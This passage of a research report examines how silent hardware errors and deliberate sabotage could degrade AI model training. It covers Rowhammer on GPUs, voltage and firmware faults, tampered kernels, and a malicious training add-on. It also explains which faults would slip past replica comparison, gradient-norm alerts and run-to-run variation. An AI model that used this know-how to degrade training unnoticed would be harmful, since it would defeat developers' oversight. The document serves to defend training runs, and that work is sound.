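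Natural errors have also led developers to build detectors that they might never have built to defend against sabotage. By 2023 Google was repeating calculations to find faulty chips and scanning idle machines for errors. By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it immediately repeated any training step whose metrics looked suspicious. Meta built a tool that runs the same short piece of training on many servers and looks for any whose result differs, after investigations of its seven bad servers had taken from several hours to several days each. In one case, engineers traced the fault from 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, whose values had suddenly jumped to more than ten million.

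Repeating a calculation can expose a wrong result whether a worn transistor or an attacker caused it. However, developers designed these checks for natural faults, which are rare and independent. Zheng and colleagues' method assumes that at least one of the copies it compares is healthy. That is reasonable for worn-out GPUs, but an attacker might cause the same error in all copies of a calculation, as fast16 did.

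## What do silent errors do to a model in training?

Most silent errors do a model no lasting harm, and most of the rest visibly break the run. A smaller share let training finish but leave the model somewhat worse than it should be. The evidence comes from models far smaller than today's largest, and mostly from runs that covered only the beginning of training.

### One wrong bit

How much harm a flipped bit does depends mainly on which bit it is. If $s$ is the sign bit of a bfloat16 number, $E$ the whole number stored in its exponent bits and $F$ the one stored in its fraction bits, its value is

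$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{F}{128}\right).$$

The number 0.5 has $E = 126$ and $F = 0$. Flipping one of its bits can give any of these results:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | $2.7 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Highest exponent bit | $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |

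Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the number by less than 1%, which is no worse than ordinary rounding. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping exponent bit $j$, counting from 0 at the lowest, multiplies the number by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the highest exponent bit, the factor is $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

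That highest bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, so flipping it makes a small number enormous. Numbers from 1 up to 2 become infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. In numbers of 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks them almost to zero, which usually does much less harm.

Altenbernd flipped bits during matrix multiplication in about one of every ten training steps of a 60-million-parameter model, testing every bit position. After 1,000 steps, only flips in the exponent had measurably changed the loss, and flips in the highest exponent bits produced NaN.

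Real faults often corrupt more than one bit. For *LLM-PRISM*, engineers from Nvidia and two universities simulated defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. One defect in a matrix unit corrupted small square patches of a matrix, with the same bit wrong in every affected number. A defect in the chip's cache corrupted an entire row.

### From a wrong number to the weights

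A wrong number harms the model only if it changes the weights. Before it can do that, it passes through several operations, some of which shrink the error and some of which spread it.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, $C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$. If the chip gets one multiplication wrong, one entry of $C$ is wrong. If an entry in row $i$ of $A$ is wrong, the chip uses it to compute every entry in row $i$ of $C$, so that whole row is wrong.

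Normalisation then limits the error's size. At each layer, the software divides the numbers that represent a token by their root mean square, which brings their typical size to 1. If an error sets one of 4,096 such numbers to a million, normalisation reduces it to about 64, the square root of 4,096, but also shrinks the other 4,095 to nearly zero. The model therefore loses nearly everything it had computed about that token. Each layer also adds its output to a running total that later layers use, so a large error in that total keeps affecting later calculations.

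The chip recomputes these intermediate numbers at each training step, so a corrupted one affects the weights only through the gradient calculated from it. This may be why many errors in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, cause little more than a brief rise in the loss.

Errors in the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, can reach the weights more directly. Each layer's calculation uses the result from the layer after it, so an error near the end of the model can spread to the weights of every earlier layer. In Altenbernd's experiments, the gradient norm was normally about 2. Backward errors raised it to between 100 and $10^{19}$, and occasionally to infinity, while forward errors never caused such a jump.

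Averaging across replicas dilutes modest errors but does little against one of $10^{19}$. *LLM-PRISM* found, in training on 16 GPUs, that errors in the weight gradients were mostly harmless, while errors in the forward pass and in the gradients passed between layers did much more damage. The paper attributes this partly to averaging, but that can't be the whole explanation, because any error on one GPU ends up in that GPU's share of the gradient and is diluted equally. Errors in the forward pass and in the gradients passed between layers probably do more damage because they spread to other layers, while an error in one layer's weight gradient stays in that layer.

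Next comes gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that shrinks the whole gradient if its norm exceeds a limit $\tau$:

$$\tilde{g} = g \times \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|g\|}\right).$$

If the clipping limit is 1 and an error raises the gradient norm from 2 to a million, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one millionth. The correct part of the gradient nearly vanishes, which wastes every replica's work for that step. If the norm overflows to infinity, the multiplier becomes zero, so the optimizer gets no new information and continues in the direction of its recent updates.

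The usual optimizer, Adam, limits the damage further. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of the gradient's square, and it moves the weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$. With common settings, a new gradient $G$ enters $m$ with a weight of 0.1 and $v$ with a weight of 0.001. If $G$ is so large that it swamps everything before it, the move is

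$$\frac{0.1\,G}{\sqrt{0.001\,G^2}} \approx 3.2$$

times the learning rate, however large $G$ was. But the weight keeps moving the wrong way for a few dozen steps while $m$ fades, by about 32 learning rates in total. The inflated $\sqrt{v}$ takes about 1,400 steps to halve, and until it has shrunk back the weight hardly responds to correct gradients. One such weight among billions is unimportant, but a spreading error can do this to a great many at once.

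Altenbernd kept a fault active for several consecutive steps in a 60-million-parameter model. The updates suddenly grew, then the loss rose for a while and settled slightly above its earlier path. After 1,000 steps, the average loss was 4.30 both without a fault and with a one-step fault, and 4.35 with a nine-step fault. With gradient clipping turned off, a single corrupted gradient could make $v$ infinite, and training stalled.

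The studies disagree about the forward pass. Altenbernd found it robust to errors, while *LLM-PRISM* found that errors there were among the most likely to crash the run. The faults were probably too different for a fair comparison, since Altenbernd flipped individual bits and *LLM-PRISM* reproduced patterns of corrupted numbers, in some runs at every step.

### Fifteen faulty machines

Ma and colleagues used real hardware faults, which avoided the problem of imitating them. They paired each of 15 faulty machines with a healthy one, ran identical training on both, and compared the two at three levels. They made the calculations fully deterministic, so any difference had to come from faulty hardware.

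To measure errors in individual parts of the model, the researchers replaced the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's after each part, so that errors didn't accumulate. Twelve of the 15 machines produced errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the numbers in the attention outputs were wrong, while on several others fewer than one in a hundred million were. Errors came in bursts separated by long quiet periods. On four machines, the average error in the wrong numbers was at times more than 100 times the correct value.

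For the effect on a single training step, they let errors run through the whole step and then reset the weights to the healthy machine's. The model had the same design and size as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The measure was the size of the error in the gradient relative to the true gradient, at the worst step:

$$\max_t \frac{\|g'_t - g_t\|}{\|g_t\|}.$$

This was 5.1% on the worst machine and under 2% on 12 of the 15. Errors that looked serious inside a layer were therefore mostly small by the end of the step. In a run with 100 replicas, averaging would reduce even the 5.1% to roughly 0.05%.

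Finally, they trained for 2,500 steps without any correction. On all 15 machines, the weights drifted while the loss stayed normal. One machine matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly. The weights drifted at similar speeds on machines with very different error rates, which suggests that an error only needs to start the drift.

Drift alone is therefore poor evidence of damage. Training can end at many different sets of weights that are about equally good, and a tiny disturbance or a change in the order of the training data is enough to send it towards a different one. The experiment also ran for only 2,500 steps, and the learning rate was still rising to its full value for the first 2,000.

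Serious damage appeared only in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a narrower task. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of multiple-choice questions, for a total of 90 runs on the faulty machines. Even there, most of the models scored about as well as those from the healthy machine, and their answers usually differed from the healthy model's about as much as they would have if the training data had been in a different order.

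Two runs on the same machine ended with an accuracy of zero, while the healthy machine scored 91% and 87%. In the first, the loss spiked near the end of training. Spikes on three machines in the middle of fine-tuning did no lasting harm, because training had time to recover. An accuracy of zero is much worse than guessing, so nobody would mistake it for slight underperformance.

### Injecting errors into healthy GPUs

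Fifteen machines can show only the faults they happen to have. Researchers can study many more by training on healthy GPUs and altering numbers to imitate faults. Three teams did this in 2026:

| Study | Models (parameters) | Training | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd | 60 million, 350 million, 1.3 billion | 10,000 steps on one GPU | Every 100 steps on average, lasting 1 to 5 steps | Loss higher by 0.08 to 0.12 |
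| Xia and colleagues | 0.6 billion, 1 billion | About 800 steps on six GPUs, from a checkpoint | 813 errors, each affecting 10 numbers | Loss higher by about 0.02 |
| *LLM-PRISM* | 124 million, 355 million | 7,664 complete runs on 16 GPUs | One faulty GPU, from very rare errors to errors at every step | 57–76% of runs unharmed |

In Altenbernd's runs, a loss increase of 0.1 meant that the damaged models had only reached the loss that clean models reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so the errors had wasted 30 to 40% of the training. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. He calls the error rates stress tests, because real hardware fails much less often.

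When Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time instead of ten, training diverged completely. They also compared errors in different parts of the model and found that the errors that raised the loss most at first were not the ones that did the most lasting harm. Some errors in the attention calculation barely changed the loss at first but left the biggest difference at the end.

*LLM-PRISM* is the largest of the three and followed each run to the end. It measures quality by perplexity, $e^{\text{loss}}$, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The clean model had a perplexity of 28.5. Repeated clean runs varied by up to 1%, so *LLM-PRISM* counted a run as unharmed if its perplexity was within 1% of 28.5.

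### Can errors make a model moderately worse?

Silent errors can degrade a model in training, but only if they are frequent, and strong enough to do harm without crashing the run. Altenbernd varied how often one fault occurred in his smallest model. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 in a clean run, 7.38 with errors at every step, 4.77 with errors at one step in ten, and 4.33 with errors at one in a hundred. Errors at one step in a thousand made no difference. *LLM-PRISM* likewise found no effect on perplexity when errors occurred in 1% of steps or fewer, and harm from 5% upwards.

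The same team sorted the runs by what happened to the loss. In some, it spiked and recovered. In others, it spiked so often that it kept rising. In a third group, the loss settled above that of a clean run with no NaNs or obvious instability, which is the pattern a saboteur would want. In the last group, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted away from those of a clean run.

The share of runs that finished with a changed perplexity depended on the number format. For the smaller model in bfloat16, 26.9% of runs crashed and 6.3% finished with a changed perplexity. In an older 16-bit format with fewer exponent bits, fewer runs crashed (16.7%) and more finished with a changed perplexity (11.0%). In 8-bit training, 41.9% crashed and only 0.5% finished with a changed perplexity. Developers who train in 8 bits may therefore be less exposed to quiet damage from random errors, though more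 of their runs may crash.

The researchers chose how often each fault occurred, so these percentages are not the odds that a real faulty GPU will quietly harm a model. Some of the runs that finished worse had also produced NaNs, which an engineer could have noticed. But a bfloat16 run could finish without diverging and still have a perplexity up to 400% above normal.

The evidence on drifting runs is less convincing. *LLM-PRISM* tested the larger models on two language tasks and found lower scores even where perplexity was close to normal. One of the tasks, the Winograd Schema Challenge, has fewer than 300 questions, so chance alone can move a small model's score by a few points. Perplexity may well miss some damage, but these drops don't show how much.

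Natural errors are probably too rare to set a large run back much. At the rate ByteDance observed, a 54-day run on 10,000 GPUs would have about seven incidents. If each incident lost 40 steps, as in Altenbernd's experiments, the total would be 280 steps out of perhaps a million. One incident can include many errors, though. A GPU that made frequent errors for weeks could set training back much further, but it would also be one of the easier faulty GPUs to find.

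### Do the results hold for frontier models?

The largest model in the injection experiments had 1.3 billion parameters, and Poolside's larger model has more than 170 times as many. Ma and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion parameters, but for only 2,500 steps. *LLM-PRISM* used an average of about 1.5 hours of computing per run.

The models were also very early in training. Xia and colleagues report that errors raised the loss of their 1-billion-parameter model by 0.017 and its perplexity by 4. Together these imply a perplexity of roughly 230, as expected from a model that has barely started learning. In Altenbernd's clean runs, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did no better than the 350-million-parameter one, so it had not trained long enough to benefit from its size.

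Some of these limitations probably exaggerate the damage. Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on a faulty machine and Altenbernd used a single GPU, whereas a large run would dilute the errors of one faulty GPU. Models are also more sensitive early in training. In separate tests on 12 faulty machines, training from scratch at a high learning rate diverged on one machine and ended clearly worse on others. When the same training started from a healthy checkpoint past the early phase, the final loss on the worst machine was only 0.05% above normal.

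Silent errors can do more harm in larger models. One of those 12 machines trained two smaller models without harm but produced NaN on a model with wider layers. Skipping the affected steps did not help, and training diverged. A larger model may put more load on the chips and so trigger more errors, and some of its values may be closer to the limits of the number format. Poolside's faulty machine also did more harm in the run with larger values. Splitting a layer across several chips could add to the harm, because a wrong number on one chip can then reach the others within the same step, before any averaging.

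It is also unclear whether small harms add up or fade over a million steps. Altenbernd's models had not caught up after 10,000 steps, but they had little chance to recover because errors were still occurring. None of these studies stopped the errors halfway through a long run and measured how much damage remained at the end.

Only *LLM-PRISM* measured final quality after complete runs. Its models had at most 355 million parameters, far fewer than the models companies now deploy, and trained on a single collection of Wikipedia text. Meta had no reference run to compare with its largest Llama 3 model, so nobody knows whether silent errors made that model slightly worse.

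## Can an attacker make hardware miscalculate on purpose?

Yes, but nobody has publicly used a hardware fault to make a model moderately worse during training. The best-studied method, Rowhammer, flips bits in a GPU's memory. Researchers have used it to ruin image classifiers on workstation cards, but have not managed this on the data-centre GPUs that train large models. An attacker could also push a chip outside its safe voltage or clock range, tamper with its firmware, or slip bad parts into the supply chain, but there is much less evidence about how these attacks would affect a GPU.

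### Rowhammer on graphics cards

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. The memory restores every charge many times a second, but a program that reads certain rows fast enough can drain a neighbouring cell before it is restored, which turns a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. The program never writes to the data it changes, so it can corrupt memory that belongs to another user. Researchers have known about this in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

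Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to deliberately flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They attacked three GPUs, spending about 30 hours on each section of memory they tested. They flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. They flipped none on a laptop RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

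Stronger attacks followed in 2026. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes one called GeForge. Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer* to find out how common the weakness is. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same Toronto laboratory as GPUHammer, presents the most powerful attack so far.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips found | Cards without flips |
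|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 8 (about 16 per GB) | A100, RTX 3080 |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX 6000 | 1,171 and 202 | Not reported |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | 233 to 4,051 per GB | 8 newer RTX 6000 Ada cards |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 per GB | Several, including newer cards and the A30, which has HBM2 |

The highest rate in the table is about one flippable bit in 23,000. It comes from a single A5000 and may not be typical, because Hu and colleagues found a seventeenfold difference between cards of the same model.

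### What a flip does to a finished model

GPUHammer attacked models that were already trained and in use. The attacker and the victim took turns on one GPU, and the attacker arranged for the victim's weights to be stored on a memory cell prone to bit flips. Lin and colleagues tested five image classifiers with weights stored in a 16-bit format. They made 50 attempts per model, with the flip hitting a different weight each time, and reported the worst result.

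Two of the flips changed the highest exponent bit of a weight and cut the models' accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the score expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Two other flips changed fraction bits, and accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Neither result would help a saboteur who wanted a slightly worse model. Flips in the middle exponent bits might reduce accuracy by an amount in between, but the attacker can only use the weak cells that a card happens to have.

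### Error correction and its cost

The main defence is ECC, which on these cards can correct one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two. It would have corrected all eight of GPUHammer's flips. Owners of GDDR6 cards can choose whether to turn it on. Lin and colleagues found that it took up 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. Nvidia responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by urging customers to enable ECC (The Hacker News, 2025), but the cloud provider that rented out three of the four cards in the GPUThor study did not let its customers do so.

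GPUThor then showed that ECC does not fully protect a GPU. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that went undetected. The detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each crashed the GPU until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues also found a slower way to locate useful weak cells without causing a crash, which took about four days on one card.

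Even so, this is a poor way to stay hidden, because the card counts the errors it corrects and a sudden rise can reveal an attack, although Lin and colleagues warn that this monitoring has gaps. A new driver alone does not fix the problem. In August 2026, Nvidia told customers to watch these counts and unexpected resets, according to OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for research. Nvidia also advised them to combine ECC with limits on which parts of the host computer's memory a GPU can reach, and to use data-centre products where security matters most.

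### From a shared card to a training cluster

Large training runs use data-centre GPUs with HBM. None of these studies flipped a bit in HBM on a working GPU, but HBM is not immune. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports bit flips in six HBM2 chips mounted on test boards, and an undocumented defence in a modern one. The boards gave far more direct control of the memory than a program on a GPU has. Newer HBM also has ECC inside the memory chips, which would hide many flips and make one that is useful to an attacker harder to produce.

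When a developer has a cluster to itself, no outsiders share its GPUs. To corrupt a training run with Rowhammer, an attacker would first need to get a program running alongside the training job. That program would take memory and time from the job, whose speed engineers watch closely.

Training is also a harder target than a deployed model, where a corrupted weight stays wrong until someone reloads the model. During training, the chips recompute most numbers at every step. A corrupted weight would last longer, but only in one data-parallel replica, which would then no longer match the others. Poolside routinely compares replicas to detect such mismatches.

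Rowhammer may be more useful for gaining control of a machine. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped a bit in the tables that record where each program's data sits in GPU memory, which let them read and change anything on the card. They then altered a single instruction in Nvidia's matrix arithmetic library. This reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers to about 0.1% and changed their running time by less than 7%.

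Lin and colleagues altered randomly chosen instructions 1,000 times over 24 hours and found no change that harmed all the models, whereas a systematic search succeeded in under two hours. They call the attack stealthy because it hardly affects the running time and because users who can't inspect the code on the GPU can't detect the change. But anyone using the model would see at once that it had stopped working. They searched for the greatest harm, so the result doesn't show how easily the same access could produce a modest degradation.

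GPUThor achieved a similar takeover with ECC on, then gained full control of the host computer. Even in a company that doesn't share its machines with outsiders, an employee with an ordinary account, as the ByteDance intern presumably had, could use Rowhammer to gain administrator privileges if the GPUs were vulnerable. Any tampering after that would be done through software.

### Voltage and clock speed

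Rowhammer changes stored numbers, but an attacker could also make the arithmetic itself go wrong by changing the chip's voltage or clock speed. In each clock cycle, signals must pass through a chain of transistors and settle. A lower voltage slows the transistors and a faster clock gives them less time, so beyond some point the slowest signals arrive late and the chip records a wrong bit. Late signals also cause some natural faults.

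In 2019, European researchers made Intel processors miscalculate in an attack called Plundervolt. Software with administrator rights lowered the voltage until multiplications inside a protected area of the chip came out wrong. Intel responded with an update that disabled the voltage control used in the attack. The attack mattered because the protected area is supposed to be safe even from an administrator. Training jobs usually have no such protection, so an administrator could edit the code instead. The only advantage of a voltage fault would be that someone who later checked the code would find nothing wrong.

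The main weakness of such an attack is the attacker's limited control over the errors, since the chip's slowest circuits and the data passing through them determine which numbers go wrong. Chips of the same model also tolerate different voltages, so a setting that causes occasional errors on one GPU might crash a second and leave a third unaffected. The errors stop when someone restores the normal setting, so a suspect GPU would test clean after engineers reset it.

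Researchers have also used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to cause faults in small devices such as smart cards. These attacks need equipment beside each chip, so they would be impractical against thousands of GPUs.

### Firmware and the supply chain

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and manages a device. On recent Nvidia GPUs, a small separate processor runs firmware that configures the card. Malicious firmware could hold the voltage slightly too low while reporting a normal value, much as Stuxnet showed operators normal readings. The malicious firmware would remain after the operating system was reinstalled, and one update could put it on every GPU in a cluster.

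The obstacle is getting a GPU to run such firmware. Nvidia's GPUs check its digital signature first, so an attacker would need the company's signing key, an accomplice inside the company or a flaw in the check. There appears to be no published case of anyone using GPU firmware to degrade training.

More simply, a supplier could mix worn or rejected GPUs into a delivery. Their faults would look natural because they would come from ordinary wear or defects. Burn-in testing would catch some of these GPUs, but the 13 faulty ones that Lei and colleagues found at ByteDance had all passed the company's stress tests. However, the saboteur could not choose what the faults did, and engineers would remove the bad GPUs as they found them. An unusual number of failures from one delivery would also point to the supplier.

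Someone who could change a chip's design might build in arithmetic errors. Intel did this by accident with its Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993. A table that the chip used for division lacked five entries, so a few divisions came out slightly wrong. Intel estimated that this would happen once in nine billion random divisions. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his results were inconsistent. He traced the error to his Pentium after an older type of processor gave the right answer, which a second Pentium would not have done because it would have had the same flaw.

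A deliberate flaw of this kind would be very hard to find by comparing machines. But engineers finish a chip's design long before the training run it might spoil, so the saboteur would have to guess what arithmetic that run would use. Many customers would also buy the same chip, and any of them could notice the flaw.

### Absorbed or visible

| Route | Access needed | Control over which numbers go wrong | How long it lasts | What could reveal it |
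|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | A program running on the same GPU | Limited to the card's weak cells | Until something rewrites the data | Error counts, crashes, lost speed |
| Voltage or clock | Administrator rights | Very little | While the setting stays in place | Changed settings, GPUs that later test clean |
| Firmware | Signing key, accomplice or flaw | Little, if it only changes settings | Until someone replaces the firmware | Comparison with the official version |
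| Bad parts | A place in the supply chain | None | Until engineers remove the part | Failures clustered in one delivery |
| Altered design | The chip's designer or manufacturer | Potentially high | The life of the chip | Comparison with a different type of chip |

An attacker who can't choose which bits to change has a serious problem, because the result will be a mixture of small errors that mostly fade and large ones that cause crashes or loss spikes. In *LLM-PRISM*, about four bfloat16 runs crashed for every one that finished with a changed perplexity.

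The number of faults needed is another problem for an attacker. Each of Altenbernd's faults set a small model back by 30 to 40 steps. If the same held in a run of a million steps, it would take about 1,250 faults, or 23 a day for 54 days, to set training back by 5%. Setting it back by half would take about 230 a day. At ByteDance's natural rate, 10,000 GPUs would have about seven incidents in that time. One persistent fault can produce many errors, so an attacker might need fewer separate faults, but a GPU that made errors so often would be easier to find.

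Deliberate faults do have one advantage over natural ones, which is that an attacker can repeat them on many machines. Suppose a fault adds an error of size $e$ to a replica's gradient. With $R$ replicas, the error that remains after averaging is

$$\frac{e}{R} \ \text{(one faulty replica)}, \qquad \frac{e}{\sqrt{R}} \ \text{(unrelated errors in all)}, \qquad e \ \text{(the same error in all)}.$$

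Averaging over a hundred replicas shrinks an error of 1% to 0.01% if one replica is faulty and to 0.1% if all of them make unrelated errors. If they all make the same error, it stays at 1%. An error of 1% is probably too small to stand out in the gradient norm, and comparing the replicas would show no difference between them.

It is unclear whether such an error would harm the model. The worst machine in Ma and colleagues' study had gradient errors of up to 5.1% in single steps, and the loss still looked normal over 2,500 steps of uncorrected training. But those errors came in bursts, and an error that always pushed the weights in the same direction might do more damage over a million steps. None of the published experiments tested this.

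The attacker would also need a cause that acts identically on every machine. Rowhammer and voltage faults depend on each chip's weak points, so they would mostly produce unrelated errors. Firmware that changed only voltages would have the same limitation. An altered chip design, or firmware that could edit the numbers in memory, could produce identical errors, but these require the most access. Changing the training code, which is already the same on every machine, would be far easier.

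## Can tampered training software lower quality unnoticed?

Tampered software could probably make a large model worse for some time before anyone noticed, and it is more practical than faulty hardware. Every replica runs the same code, so averaging does not dilute an error in it. The error also persists when engineers replace a machine or restart from a checkpoint. Accidental bugs show that experts can spend days looking for such an error in a real run. The published attacks are weaker evidence, because researchers tested their effect on quality only in small classifiers.

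### Who can change the code?

A researcher's own code describes the model, the loss and settings such as the learning rate. Many other programs then turn that description into arithmetic on thousands of GPUs. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who work at ByteDance and the University of Michigan, warn in *OpGuard* that faults can start in any of these layers:

| Layer | What it does | Who can usually change it | A fault it can have |
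|---|---|---|---|
| Model code and configuration | Defines the model, the loss and the settings | The developer's researchers | A small slip that changes the intended calculation |
| Training framework | Divides the work among GPUs and combines the gradients | The developer's engineers, open-source contributors | Two frameworks leaving different tokens out of the loss |
| Compiler | Rewrites the program to run faster | Compiler authors, chip makers | Wrong results when it merges operations in unusual cases |
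| Kernels | Do the arithmetic on the GPU | Chip makers, the developer's performance engineers | Results that depend on which operation finishes first |
| Communication library | Moves numbers between GPUs | Chip makers, the developer's engineers | Sending old numbers left in memory |
| Data loader | Delivers the text for each step | Data engineers, storage administrators | Batches in the wrong order that look valid |

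Few developers can avoid software written by outsiders. PyTorch, a widely used framework, has a compiler that typically makes a program run 1.5 to 2 times as fast, according to *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)* (ezyang, 2025). The compiler can also reorganise memory use and the communication between GPUs. A company spending millions on a run has a strong reason to use the compiler, even though the GPUs then run different code from what the researcher wrote.

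Outside software also changes constantly. The US government's Argonne National Laboratory keeps its own copy of a PyTorch training library and merged changes from the public version 46 times in seven weeks, according to its slides (2026). After each merge, the staff run 50 training steps with every source of randomness fixed. The loss, gradient norm and peak memory use must exactly match a saved baseline. If they don't, the staff search for the change responsible.

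An intruder may not need a privileged account. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins, who belongs to an IBM team that clients hire to attack their systems, describes an attacker who finds a password-like token on a shared drive and uses it to edit a file in the company's code repository. The training system automatically fetches and runs the new version, which gives the attacker control of the machine. Hawkins's example ends with stolen credentials, but someone with that control could also alter the training. Requiring a second person to approve every change would block this route, if the token could not override the requirement.

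### Bugs as natural experiments

While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers had to deal with a fault in outside software, a simple summation in PyTorch. In a discussion that the company published in April 2025, they said it caused a crash once in every hundred or thousand steps. One of them called the crash "very easy to dismiss", according to the annotated excerpts in *GPT-4.5*. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* reports that when the team voted on possible causes, the real one got the fewest votes.

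OpenAI mostly used its own kernels but relied on PyTorch's for minor operations, so its run used a PyTorch code path that most users never reach. An engineer found the bug by reading through such paths, and correcting one line also fixed several other problems whose symptoms had seemed unrelated. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* calls the results "silent correctness failures", but the engineers themselves describe crashes. The case therefore shows how hard a rare fault is to diagnose, but is weaker evidence about hidden damage to a model.

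Zhou and colleagues describe a much subtler bug at ByteDance, in a run on about a thousand GPUs. A kernel had a race condition, meaning its result depended on which of two operations finished first. When rare patterns of tokens occurred, the kernel corrupted a few rows of the gradient for the table that turns tokens into numbers. The loss first differed from that of a correct run at step 3,081, by about 0.00001 in a loss of more than 4. At the next step, the corrupted weights spread the error to other GPUs.

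Monitoring eventually detected the problem through an alert on the gradient norm, but expert engineers then spent five days switching features off and swapping kernels without finding the cause. Argonne's 50-step test would probably have missed this bug too, since it had no effect for more than 3,000 steps.

An error that came to light in October 2024 had no such moment of onset. It affected gradient accumulation, which lets a developer process a large batch in several pieces when the GPU's memory can't hold it all at once. Suppose piece $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and an average loss of $\ell_k$. The correct loss for the batch and the one that widely used training libraries calculated were

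$$L = \frac{\sum_k n_k \ell_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad L_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_k .$$

If one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct loss is 1.1. The wrong formula gives 1.5, and it counts each token in the short piece five times as much as it should. The two formulas agree when all pieces have the same number of tokens, as they usually do in pre-training. The error therefore mattered mainly in fine-tuning, where examples differ in length. Nothing crashed, and the loss still fell as the model trained. The mistake showed only in a comparison with the same batch processed in one piece.

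ByteDance had a similar problem: two frameworks had long differed in which tokens they counted towards the loss. Zhou and colleagues found the mismatch with a tool that records a fingerprint of the numbers after each main operation, such as an attention block, in both a suspect run and a reference run. The tool reports the first operation where the two runs differ by even one bit. In eight months it helped to diagnose 20 bugs in ByteDance's production systems, 11 of them difficult and long unsolved, and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes.

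Engineers found all of these bugs because something eventually prompted them to look. A bug that made a model slightly worse from the first step and never set off an alarm would not be on any such list. Accidental bugs also aren't designed to stay hidden, so a competent saboteur's changes might be harder to detect than these cases suggest.

### A malicious extension

Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (July 2026) published *(A)iSpy*, an attack built as an add-on to training software. Such add-ons let a framework support many types of chip, and some can read and change the gradients and weights during training. The team built versions that steal a developer's training settings or strengthen backdoors, and another that only makes the finished model worse.

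For that version, the attacker must be a trusted engineer or get the developer to install a tampered library. The attacker does not need to know the model, the data or the test that the developer will use. Rahaman and colleagues tried it on three image classifiers and three sets of images, with three runs for each combination:

| Images | Model | Accuracy of clean runs (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
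| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.7 ± 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 91.8 ± 0.1 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.8 ± 0.1 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.1 ± 0.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 70.8 ± 0.4 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 65.8 ± 0.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 69.6 ± 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 67.2 ± 0.4 | 1.5 |

The average loss was 1.4 points. The attack was meant to cause a loss of 1 to 3 points, and it did so in five of the nine cases. Rahaman and colleagues argue that a loss of this size falls within the normal variation between runs, so a developer would blame poor settings or bad luck.

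Rahaman and colleagues' own figures mostly contradict this. The ± figures are standard deviations across the clean runs, and in seven of the nine cases the loss was at least three times the standard deviation. Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, but a developer who had trained a few clean copies would have noticed most of these attacks. Rahaman and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the damage is hard to recognise without such a comparison. Training clean copies of a small image classifier takes little compute, but developers of frontier language models usually have no reference run.

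The ImageNet results are narrower than they look because the researchers started with fully trained models and trained them further on part of ImageNet's validation set. They did not test this version of the attack on any language model. ResNet-50 has about 23 million parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as Poolside's larger model.

Rahaman and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the attack better. But ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than the smaller ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets, and lost less only on ImageNet. They also used different attack strengths for the two models in each comparison, so we can't tell from these experiments how the damage changes with model size.

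Researchers showed that their backdoor and theft attacks work inside ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running and training models, which gives add-ons unusually wide access during training. PyTorch gives add-ons less access. They have to use documented connection points to reach the same numbers, so a reviewer can search the code for those.

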